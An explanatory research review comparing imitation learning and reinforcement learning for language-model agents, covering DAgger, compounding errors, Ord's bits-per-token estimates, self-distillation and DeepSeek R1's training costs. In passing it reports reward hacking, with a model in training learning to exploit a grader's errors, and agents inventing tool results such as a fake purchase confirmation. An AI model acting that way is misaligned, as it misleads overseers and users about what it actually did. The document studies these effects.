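In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner and the expert the same kind of network, so the learner could in principle copy the expert perfectly. With a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex expert.

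Foster and colleagues also constructed cases in which interaction helps a great deal. In one two-step task, the expert's first move follows an intricate pattern. A learner that only copies the expert needs many demonstrations to learn that pattern, while one that can consult the expert makes a poor first move and learns the simple correction at the second step. They call such examples "somewhat contrived", but real tasks can have the same structure. For example, an engineer's way of finding a bug may be very hard to imitate, but undoing a change that broke the tests is easy.

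### The passive twin

DAgger changes the data the learner trains on. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) asked whether it matters who acts when the data are identical. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

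In the computer version, two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, were trained to play Atari games. One of them played, and both trained on the records of its play in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn from the same data that the active one learned from. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations on average.

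These networks estimate how many points each possible move will bring and choose the move with the highest estimate. The active network seldom plays a move it rates poorly, so the records contain little about such moves. If the passive network overrates one, there is little in the data to correct it. An active network that overrated the same move would play it, lose points and revise its estimate.

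Ostrovski and colleagues then copied a trained network and kept training the copy on games that the original continued to play. The copy started out as skilled as the original but quickly lost that skill in all except the easiest games. The gap shrank substantially when just 10% to 20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

This result is weaker evidence about language models than it looks. The passive network had to work out the value of moves from the points scored, whereas a language model learning from an expert predicts the expert's next action. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates, which is closer to copying, the gap between the two networks became much smaller, and in some games it closed.

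Passive learners can even acquire habits that seem to require action. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) examined systems that learn from records of experiments run by people or other programs and can act for themselves only when tested. These systems can learn to intervene to find out what causes what, and then use the answer. Written explanations in the training data were especially helpful. In the slow server example, a model could learn from engineers' reports the general habit of switching off a suspected cause, as well as what one engineer found.

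The experiments relied on simplifying assumptions, and the paper predicts that further training through action would generally produce more robust strategies.

### Compounding errors in language models

More recent work found a form of compounding error peculiar to language models. A model's input includes its own earlier output, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when that output already contains errors. In the paper's simple test, the model looked up numbers at every turn and added them to a running total. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this only suits tasks where the older turns don't matter.

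*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising this experiment, reports that the effect also occurred in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, and that letting the model reason in writing before answering removed it. Tool developers can also use this remedy.

However, reasoning before each answer doesn't help a model that has reached an unfamiliar situation, and there is direct evidence that models trained by imitation drift away from what the expert does. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that had learned to fix software by copying a stronger one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with that expert. The researchers ran all three on the same ten problems, 50 times each, and measured how far the students' histories were from the expert's after each turn. The distance fell slightly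 until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. This drift alone doesn't prove that the students performed worse, because two programmers can fix the same bug well in different ways.

Lauffer and colleagues found better evidence that the drift does harm when they corrected for it. They let a student begin a task, handed control to the expert after a random number of turns, and kept the runs that ended in a working repair. The student then trained on the expert's part of each run, which showed the expert recovering from the student's own mistakes. A student with 32 billion parameters initially solved 31.2% of the problems in a standard test. Training on 3,000 ordinary expert runs raised this to 36.0%. Training on a mixture of 961 expert runs and 961 rescued ones raised it to 39.0%, with about a third fewer runs.

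Training on the student's own successful runs, by contrast, helped the smaller of two students little or not at all and made the larger one much worse. Some of the successful runs contained bad habits, such as reading the same file in small pieces over and over, and the student learned those too. So the student's attempts were valuable for showing where it needed help, not as examples to follow. This doesn't count directly against RL, because Lauffer and colleagues only imitated successes, while RL also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely.

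*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version closer to the original DAgger, in which student and teacher take turns at random and the teacher labels every turn. On 466 real software problems, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 22.9% after copying the teacher's successful runs and 27.3% after DAgger. RL on the student's own attempts, with only a pass or fail at the end of each, left it at 11.6%, barely above the 11.2% it started with. The comparison is unfair to RL, which had 293 training tasks while the other methods had 2,338, but it does show that a weak model can learn much more from an expert than from its own failures.

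Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student's own actions had led to. With ordinary copying, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.13 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. As the theory of compounding error predicts, further copying improved the student's imitation in the teacher's situations but worsened it in the student's own. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades every token the student writes, developed from the same idea as DAgger.

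### What reinforcement learning adds

In DAgger and its descendants, an expert corrects the model's mistakes, whereas in RL the model has to learn to recover from them itself. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after RL on office tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The model first trained on 892 successful runs by a stronger model and then, through RL, on its own attempts at 343 tasks.

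Yu and colleagues examined 100 runs from each stage. They defined error recovery as the share of runs with at least one failed command that still succeeded. They defined self-checking as the share of changes to a system after which the model read back the result, for example by listing the tasks after creating one. Both improved with RL, but recovery was still the weakest of the five abilities measured. They suspect that recovery may need specially collected data or different training methods.

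The model's scores are consistent with greater reliability. In a test with three attempts at each task, the share of tasks it solved every time rose from 21.7% to 31.7%, while the share it solved at least once rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in recovery came from learning to recover, because a model that gets better at the tasks in general will also finish more of the runs in which a command failed. Yu and colleagues also didn't train a second copy of the model on more expert runs in place of RL, so the comparison can't show that the model needed to learn from its own attempts. RL may have had only a modest effect on recovery because it can only reinforce recoveries that happen and lead to success, and a model that rarely recovers produces few of them. An expert who takes over from a failing student produces a successful recovery in a large share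 of runs.

### Whose mistakes, and whose corrections?

Training on records of other people correcting their mistakes should work when the model makes the same mistakes. Forum threads and the histories of software projects contain many examples of people misreading an error message and then finding out what it meant. But these records don't show how to correct mistakes that only the model makes, such as reading one file in small pieces twenty times in a row.

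A model's mistakes also change as it learns, so corrections of old mistakes gradually become less useful. DAgger therefore collects new data in every round. But Lauffer and colleagues still got a clear gain from rescued runs collected from a fixed version of the student. Their best results came from mixing these with ordinary expert runs, so a developer may need the learner's own attempts for only part of the training data.

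The greater difficulty is finding an expert to correct the model's mistakes. In both software experiments, the expert was a stronger model, but a developer whose model is the best available has no stronger model to use. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts, giving the model more computing time, or giving it hints that the student doesn't see. If none of these produces a reliable correction, the developer has to rely on the model's own trial and error.

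Developers who build only tools can collect some of this data from ordinary use. When a user rejects a proposed change to a program and writes a better one, the developer gets a situation in which the model went wrong and an expert's answer to it, which is what DAgger requires. But a user who corrects every mistake immediately prevents the model from reaching situations that come several mistakes later. Lauffer and colleagues found that students learned slightly more when the expert stepped in late. Those trained on rescues from the first six turns solved 31.0% of 500 test problems, and those trained on rescues after turn 15 solved 32.6%. The difference is only eight problems, so tool builders may lose little from early correction.

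## How much does one attempt teach per unit of computing?

The amount of computing that trial and error requires depends on how much the model learns from each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much less information a model gets from a single reward at the end of an attempt than from pretraining.

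### Ord's calculation

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so finding out which one comes next could provide about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, and once a model's predictions reflect those frequencies, each new token provides only about 11 bits. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits for a model well into pretraining, which also uses the preceding text to predict the next token.

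A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the next version used about 23,000, so Ord takes 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. For agentic tasks, Ord uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were o3's own output.

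| | Information | Tokens | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | about 3 bits | 1 | 3 | |
| Reasoning attempt | at most 1 bit | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| Long agentic attempt | at most 1 bit | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times |

Rollouts from commercial coding agents now fall between the two lengths. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the company's own coding model, mentions rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

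Counting tokens probably makes RL look more efficient than it is. A chip can process many tokens of an existing text at once, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory when generating a rollout. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that otherwise defends RL, counts this as a second inefficiency, in addition to how little information the reward provides.

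These figures are all upper limits on learning, because they count the information that reaches the model. The model may absorb much less, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. But pretraining would have to be extremely wasteful to lose its advantage over long agentic attempts. By Ord's estimates, GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. If it had learned only one bit per million tokens, it would have learned 10 million bits in total, or one for every 100,000 parameters.

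If RL provides so little information, it shouldn't need to change much of a model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. A model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, of information. Training 3 million extra weights worked as well as training all 8 billion original ones. In supervised training on large data sets, however, the smallest sets of extra weights ran out of capacity and fell behind full training.

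### Why the pass rate matters

Patel, who interviewed Sutton, splits the comparison into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}.$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a sample is one labelled example or one attempt. Long attempts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, which is why Ord's ratios are large. The number of bits per sample depends on the pass rate.

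Take a question that the model answers correctly with probability p. If the developer shows it the correct answer, it gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is a large number when the answer comes as a surprise. If the developer tells it only whether its own answer was right, it gains on average at most the entropy of p:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term covers successes and the second covers failures. When p is small, successes are informative but rare, and each of the many failures gives the model almost no new information.

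| Pass rate | Seeing the correct answer | Pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 0.00002 bits |

On average, the correct answer provides at least as much information as the reward, because a learner that sees the correct answer can always work out whether its own was right. The formulas seem to favour RL at pass rates above one half, but they average over different cases. At a pass rate of 90%, they give 0.15 bits for the correct answer and 0.47 for the reward. The 0.15 counts only the case in which the model's favourite answer is right, whereas the 0.47 averages over successes and failures.

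Low pass rates and long attempts both reduce the information gained per token, and their effects multiply. A 10,000-token attempt at a problem the model solves one time in a thousand provides about a millionth of a bit per token, roughly the same as a million-token attempt at a problem it solves half the time.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common RL algorithm for language models, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 attempts out of 16 pass, every token in those 4 gets a weight of +0.75, which makes it more likely in future, and every token in the other 12 gets −0.25. A sensible first step in a failed attempt therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and learning stalls, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues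 (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, all 16 attempts fail in about 98% of groups.

RL on language models therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, whereas supervised training provides the most information when the model is nearly always wrong. Ordinary web text contains few examples of agents at work, so developers often add a stage called mid-training, which uses text that resembles the task. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, mid-training makes some attempts succeed and reduces how much RL has to change the model. A fair estimate of the computing that agentic training needs has to include this passive training too.

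### What a bit is worth

RL works much better than the calculation suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, where a step is one update of the weights after a batch of attempts. Pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many steps. With 256 attempts in each batch, ten steps of RL provide at most 2,560 bits, about the size of 320 characters of plain text.

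The essay's explanation is that pretraining provides a great deal of information, but very little of it affects whether a model can, for example, fix a program. Pretraining teaches the model to predict everything in a text, even the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which Ord gives as an example of nearly worthless information. A reward depends only on success, so it pushes the model towards succeeding, whereas the few useful bits in pretraining are obscured by the rest.

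The essay reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation gives a correction at every token. This supports the explanation above, because imitation should teach faster if the number of bits were what mattered. Lauffer and colleagues likewise found that a student model trained to copy its own successful software repairs improved little or got worse.

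For RL to teach as much as pretraining per unit of computing, each bit of reward has to be as useful as 30,000 bits of pretraining for short attempts, or 3 million for long ones. If only one in a thousand pretraining bits is relevant to the skill the developer wants, pretraining's advantage falls to a factor of 30 for short attempts and 3,000 for long ones. For a skill that rarely appears in text, such as operating one company's internal software, the relevant share may be so small that RL teaches more for both short and long attempts. But a developer who wants a model to improve at everything can use much more of the text, so pretraining keeps more of its advantage.

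The essay concedes that RL can teach only what lies a few bits away from the base model's existing behaviour, so it could not teach a language from scratch. Older programs needed so much play to learn Atari games because they started with no knowledge and RL gave them so few bits. The essay also predicts that RL will bring large gains on the tasks it rewards and little elsewhere, as does Ord. DeepMind's researchers hoped that learning one Atari game would help their program with others, but it usually got in the way. Ord therefore predicts that models trained with more RL will show fewer of the unplanned abilities that users kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

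The reward also depends on things other than the skill being trained. Attempts often fail because the model called a tool incorrectly or left out a formatting mark, even though the solution may have been right. RL removes such mistakes quickly, which may account for some of the rapid early gains.

### Richer rewards

A developer can exceed the limit of 1 bit by scoring partial success. A program that faces ten tests has eleven possible scores, which provide up to 3.5 bits. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, pretraining would still provide almost 9,000 times as much information. Finer scores raise the limit further, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

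Partial scores help more on tasks the model almost never completes. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a model learning to sort words into categories. When the model was rewarded only for exact matches, it had almost nothing to learn from, and its average score stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts. When it was scored on how close its answer came in meaning to a "parent" model's answer, its average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two scores measure different things, so their levels aren't comparable.

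A value function estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed while it is in progress. If the estimate drops sharply after one command, training can penalise that command instead of the whole attempt. The developer can also abandon hopeless attempts early. Value functions were standard in older RL, but *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that they have done worse than methods like GRPO on language models. Developers can also grade each step of the reasoning separately, but this requires training additional models as graders, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues note in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026).

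In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself and wins about half its games however good it gets, so each result provides close to a full bit of information. Software repair has no opponent, but developers can get a similar effect by adjusting task difficulty. When Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. Harder tasks keep the pass rate in the useful range, but they usually make each attempt longer.

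### What the agent sees

Besides the reward, an agent receives file listings, error messages and test results. It can read these when it chooses its next command, but standard training doesn't teach it to predict them. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of research agents that work for 5 to 30 minutes and produce detailed logs, which RL reduces to one number.

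*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends that supervised training on an agent's records cover only the tokens the agent wrote. It warns that a model trained to predict what a tool returns may start inventing the result instead of calling the tool. For example, a web agent might make up a confirmation page and carry on as though the purchase had gone through.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *ECHO* (2026) that this rule wastes the richest part of an agent's experience. They trained agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Fewer than 15% of attempts often succeeded with their smallest model, so GRPO learned little from most of them. Their method keeps GRPO for the model's own tokens and adds the pretraining loss for the terminal's replies:

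$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{terminal}}.$$

The model has to process the replies anyway, so the extra term adds almost no computing and requires no further attempts. It also lets the model learn from failed attempts, since the reply to a command shows what the command does even when it doesn't solve the task.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the method on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with open models from the Qwen3 family:

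| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| The same model after 15,000 expert demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

Each model made 445 attempts, five at each task, so the doubling was from 12 successes to 23 for the smaller model and from 23 to 48 for the larger one. The model that had already learned from expert demonstrations went from 34 to 35. On 100 easier tasks similar to the training tasks, all three improved by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The smaller model without demonstrations also matched GRPO's best overall score on the team's own tests in 240 steps instead of 460. The larger one needed just as many steps but reached a higher score.

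By a rough count, the terminal's replies contain hundreds of times more information than the reward. Before RL, the smaller model's loss on replies to a stronger model's commands was 0.29 nats per token on the easier tasks, or about 0.4 bits. An attempt with 2,000 tokens of such replies therefore provides about 800 bits, while the reward provides at most 1. But the loss fell to about 0.1 bits per token with ECHO, so the replies provide less information as the model gets better at predicting them.

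Much of this information has the same weakness as web text, because an agent rarely needs details such as the exact size of a file. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the replies four times as much weight, the agent in some runs ended up issuing commands with predictable but useless output. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) lets the agent choose what to predict. Before acting, the agent writes down what it believes about the environment and which open questions could change its next action. This raised success rates by up to 6.3 percentage points compared with predicting the environment's next output.

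Shrivastava and colleagues also tried training without any reward. They had their best small model attempt new tasks and trained it only to predict the terminal's replies. After they removed attempts with malformed commands, its pass rate rose by up to 10 points on a set of Python tasks but fell by almost 4 on a more varied set. They suspect that Python's error messages helped because they often point directly to what needs changing, whereas the other tasks depended more on settings and files that the terminal didn't display.

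### Learning from corrections

Hübotter and colleagues proposed a more direct way to use an error message, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Suppose a user asks for the numbers up to n, the model writes a program that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its answer, this time with the feedback in its context. The probability of the part that added n drops, while most of the rest hardly changes. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback towards these new ones. The model gets a correction for every token without a separate teacher.

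On a set of 131 programming-contest problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Smaller models gained less, presumably because they were worse at finding their own mistakes.

But Hübotter and colleagues had trained and evaluated on the same problems, hiding only some of the tests during training. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with half the problems set aside. On these unseen problems, SDPO lowered three models' scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while GRPO raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. SDPO still raised scores on the training problems, at first faster than GRPO, but the models' solutions became less varied, which suggests the models were memorising. So a method can extract more information from each attempt and still teach less that carries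 over to new problems.

Error messages often show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that the model has to work out the cause before it can learn from the message. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) found that criticism of each step in a mathematical solution worked better than either GRPO or self-distillation from a reference solution. But *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that search agents often did better when they could see feedback, but training didn't reliably teach them to do as well without it. After early gains, the agents fell back on stock phrases and searches barely related to the question.

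In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model read a written critique of its answer and try again, and applied ordinary RL to the whole exchange. Its second attempts improved, but its first attempts hardly did, because the model had learned to use a critique, which it doesn't have when it first answers a user. They then tried training the model to give the corrected answer straight away, and also training it to predict the critique. Both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. However, having people or another model write the critiques adds to the cost.

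Cursor uses written hints to train a commercial model, Composer. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error and carries on. One such error among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, measures how it changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that turn only. Cursor also used hints for coding style and communication, alongside ordinary RL, but doesn't report the effect of the hints separately.

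### Plentiful experience, thin signal

The calculation weakens premise 4, that beyond some level of capability a given improvement costs less through an agent's own data. An agent can produce as much experience as its developer can pay for, but if its only feedback is a reward at the end, most of that experience teaches it very little. The problem is worst on long tasks with many dependent steps, where the theoretical case for acting was strongest. Agentic training can still be the cheaper route if the developer wants a narrow skill that the model already shows occasionally, because a few bits of information about that skill may be enough.

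Reasoning RL, which a tool builder can also use, usually has shorter attempts and so gets more reward per token, but agentic RL can also learn from the environment's output. A tool builder might get some of the same information by training a model to predict the output in logs of commands that people ran, which is ordinary passive training. The ECHO experiments don't show how well this would work, because both methods they compare learn from the agent's own commands. If a model could learn nearly as much from those logs, the terminal's output would give agentic training little advantage per unit of computing.

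## What did reinforcement learning cost and gain in reasoning models?

The first reasoning models cost very little more to train than the language models they started from, even though Ord estimates that pretraining gives a model about 30,000 times as much information per token as RL on reasoning problems does. A reasoning model is a language model that learns through RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later.

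### One problem, sixteen attempts

One example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but 8 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33. A model that doesn't subtract the overlap will answer 41, and one that subtracts the multiples of 24 instead of 12 will answer 37.

DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, and describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, of which 4 end in 33, 9 in 41 and 3 in 37. A program checks only the final number, so the average score is 0.25. As well as subtracting this average from each score, DeepSeek divides the result by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here:

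$$\text{correct: } \frac{1-0.25}{0.43} \approx +1.73, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0-0.25}{0.43} \approx -0.58.$$

Every token in a solution gets that solution's weight. All 16 solutions count the multiples of 4, so the weights on that step roughly cancel out. The step that subtracts 8 appears mostly in correct solutions, so it becomes more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If only one of 16 solutions is right, it gets a weight of about +3.9, whereas if 8 are right, each gets +1.

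To train R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek did this for 32 problems at a time over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. It gave the model no examples of good reasoning. The solutions grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek chose not to use a second model to grade the reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's errors and because retraining the grader takes a lot of computing, while comparing two numbers takes almost none.

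### What the training achieved

The usual benchmark was AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solves 74% of the 2024 problems on the first try, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. R1-Zero's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then produced the final R1 by adding more RL and some supervised training, which was mainly meant to make the reasoning readable.

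The improvement was much larger in some areas than in others. DeepSeek-V3, in the middle column below, is a conventional chat model built on the same base model as R1:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Contest programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Little-known facts (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
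| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% |

The table understates what RL did, because V3 had already learned from R1's reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate reasoning from the R1 series. The small gain in software repair is the most relevant figure for agents. DeepSeek attributed it to having very little RL data for such work and expected the next version to do better.

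### What DeepSeek paid

DeepSeek is unusual in having published its costs. It counts GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip, and prices them at $2 each:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating examples for supervised training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
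| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, or about 5% of the cost of the base model. R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions cost about 4 cents each. The low total that attracted attention covers only the step from a base model to a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the base model cost about another $6 million.

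The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's trial runs with a smaller model on other chips. *How far can reasoning models scale*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that such trials can cost far more than the final run. A company may have to test many sets of problems and scoring methods before finding a combination that works.

Before DeepSeek published these figures, a researcher writing for Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. The estimate was more than three times the actual cost, even though DeepSeek had disclosed more than most companies. Estimates for more secretive companies could be further off.

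Other developers spent even less. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours of RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the computing used to pretrain its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, RL involved only about 46,000 attempts and used less than 0.01% of the computing that pretraining had. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists an RL cost of about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, a small model. But all three had a head start, because they or the models they were built from had first learned to imitate solutions written by stronger reasoning models, whose RL somebody else had already paid for.

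### Paying at each use

RL also increased the benefit of using more compute on each question. GPT-4o's AIME score rose only from 9% to 13% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The same method raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

OpenAI tested a specially trained version of o1 on the programming problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, and 362 with 10,000, which was enough for a gold medal.

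In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to longer answers. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which doesn't write out long reasoning, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. RL made the newer model somewhat better at the same answer length, but letting it write about 30 times as much improved it far more.

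If the best results take 30 times as many tokens, each answer costs about 30 times as much. Developers can spread the cost of training over more users, but they pay this cost again for every answer. By this measure, early reasoning models were cheap to train but expensive to run.

### Ord's exchange rate

OpenAI's o1 announcement charted AIME scores against the amount of compute used for RL and the amount used per answer. In both charts, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and using 100 times as much per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%.

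The second line is about twice as steep, so Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. If 100 times as much computing per answer takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same improvement through RL takes about 10,000 times as much computing for RL. Drawing a straight line through the rounded RL scores gives a lower figure, about 4,000. But a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 supports the higher figure. In that chart, 10,000 times as much RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

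By the same rule, ten times as much RL should improve a model about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens per answer. OpenAI (2025) announced that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and Ord found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same score. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but it is weak confirmation because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received.

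OpenAI also used RL to teach o3 when to search the web, run code and use other tools, so some of its improvement over o1 may come from agentic RL. Published figures don't separate that part from the rest.

Ord extends the exchange rate to pretraining using two earlier estimates, which both equate 100 times as much training with about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much pretraining, so matching one of those steps would take about a million times as much RL. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it depends on results from very different systems, including programs that play board games.

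### Why the early increases were nearly free

A large multiple of a small budget can still be a small amount. If a company's RL budget goes from 1% of its pretraining budget to 10%, the total cost of training rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Ord uses these figures to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI's actual shares aren't public. The same arithmetic gives very different results later on:

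| RL as a share of pretraining | Total training cost (pretraining = 1) | Rise in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row adds the same improvement under Ord's rule. That improvement adds almost nothing to the developer's total cost in the first rows, but multiplies it by nearly ten in the last rows.

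Whether more RL is worth the cost also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on RL and expects to spend $300 million on answering users. Raising RL spending tenfold would cost another $90 million. If that let the model get the same scores with a third of the tokens, the company would save $200 million on answers. A second tenfold increase would cost $900 million and save at most another $67 million. In practice, the company would probably use some of the improvement to offer a better model instead of a cheaper one, but the second increase would still cost ten times as much as the first.

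Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the compute used for RL would catch up with that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

Ord estimates that RL had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of that size. In October, Ord expected room for one more jump in reasoning ability before cheap growth ended. A later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL.

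### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, which published the 2025 forecast, responded in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It agreed that using more computing per answer often works better than more RL, provided the model can already solve the task that way. But RL also lets models complete tasks that they couldn't complete with any amount of computing per answer, so no exchange rate between the two applies to those tasks.

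Epoch AI also thought Ord was relying on too little evidence. The charts contained few points, the original horizontal axes had no numbers, and small details of training can change the slope. The November version of Ord's paper partly addresses the missing numbers by reproducing a labelled version of the o1 charts, which confirms the hundredfold ranges. The other two objections stand, since nearly all the RL evidence comes from one company's models.

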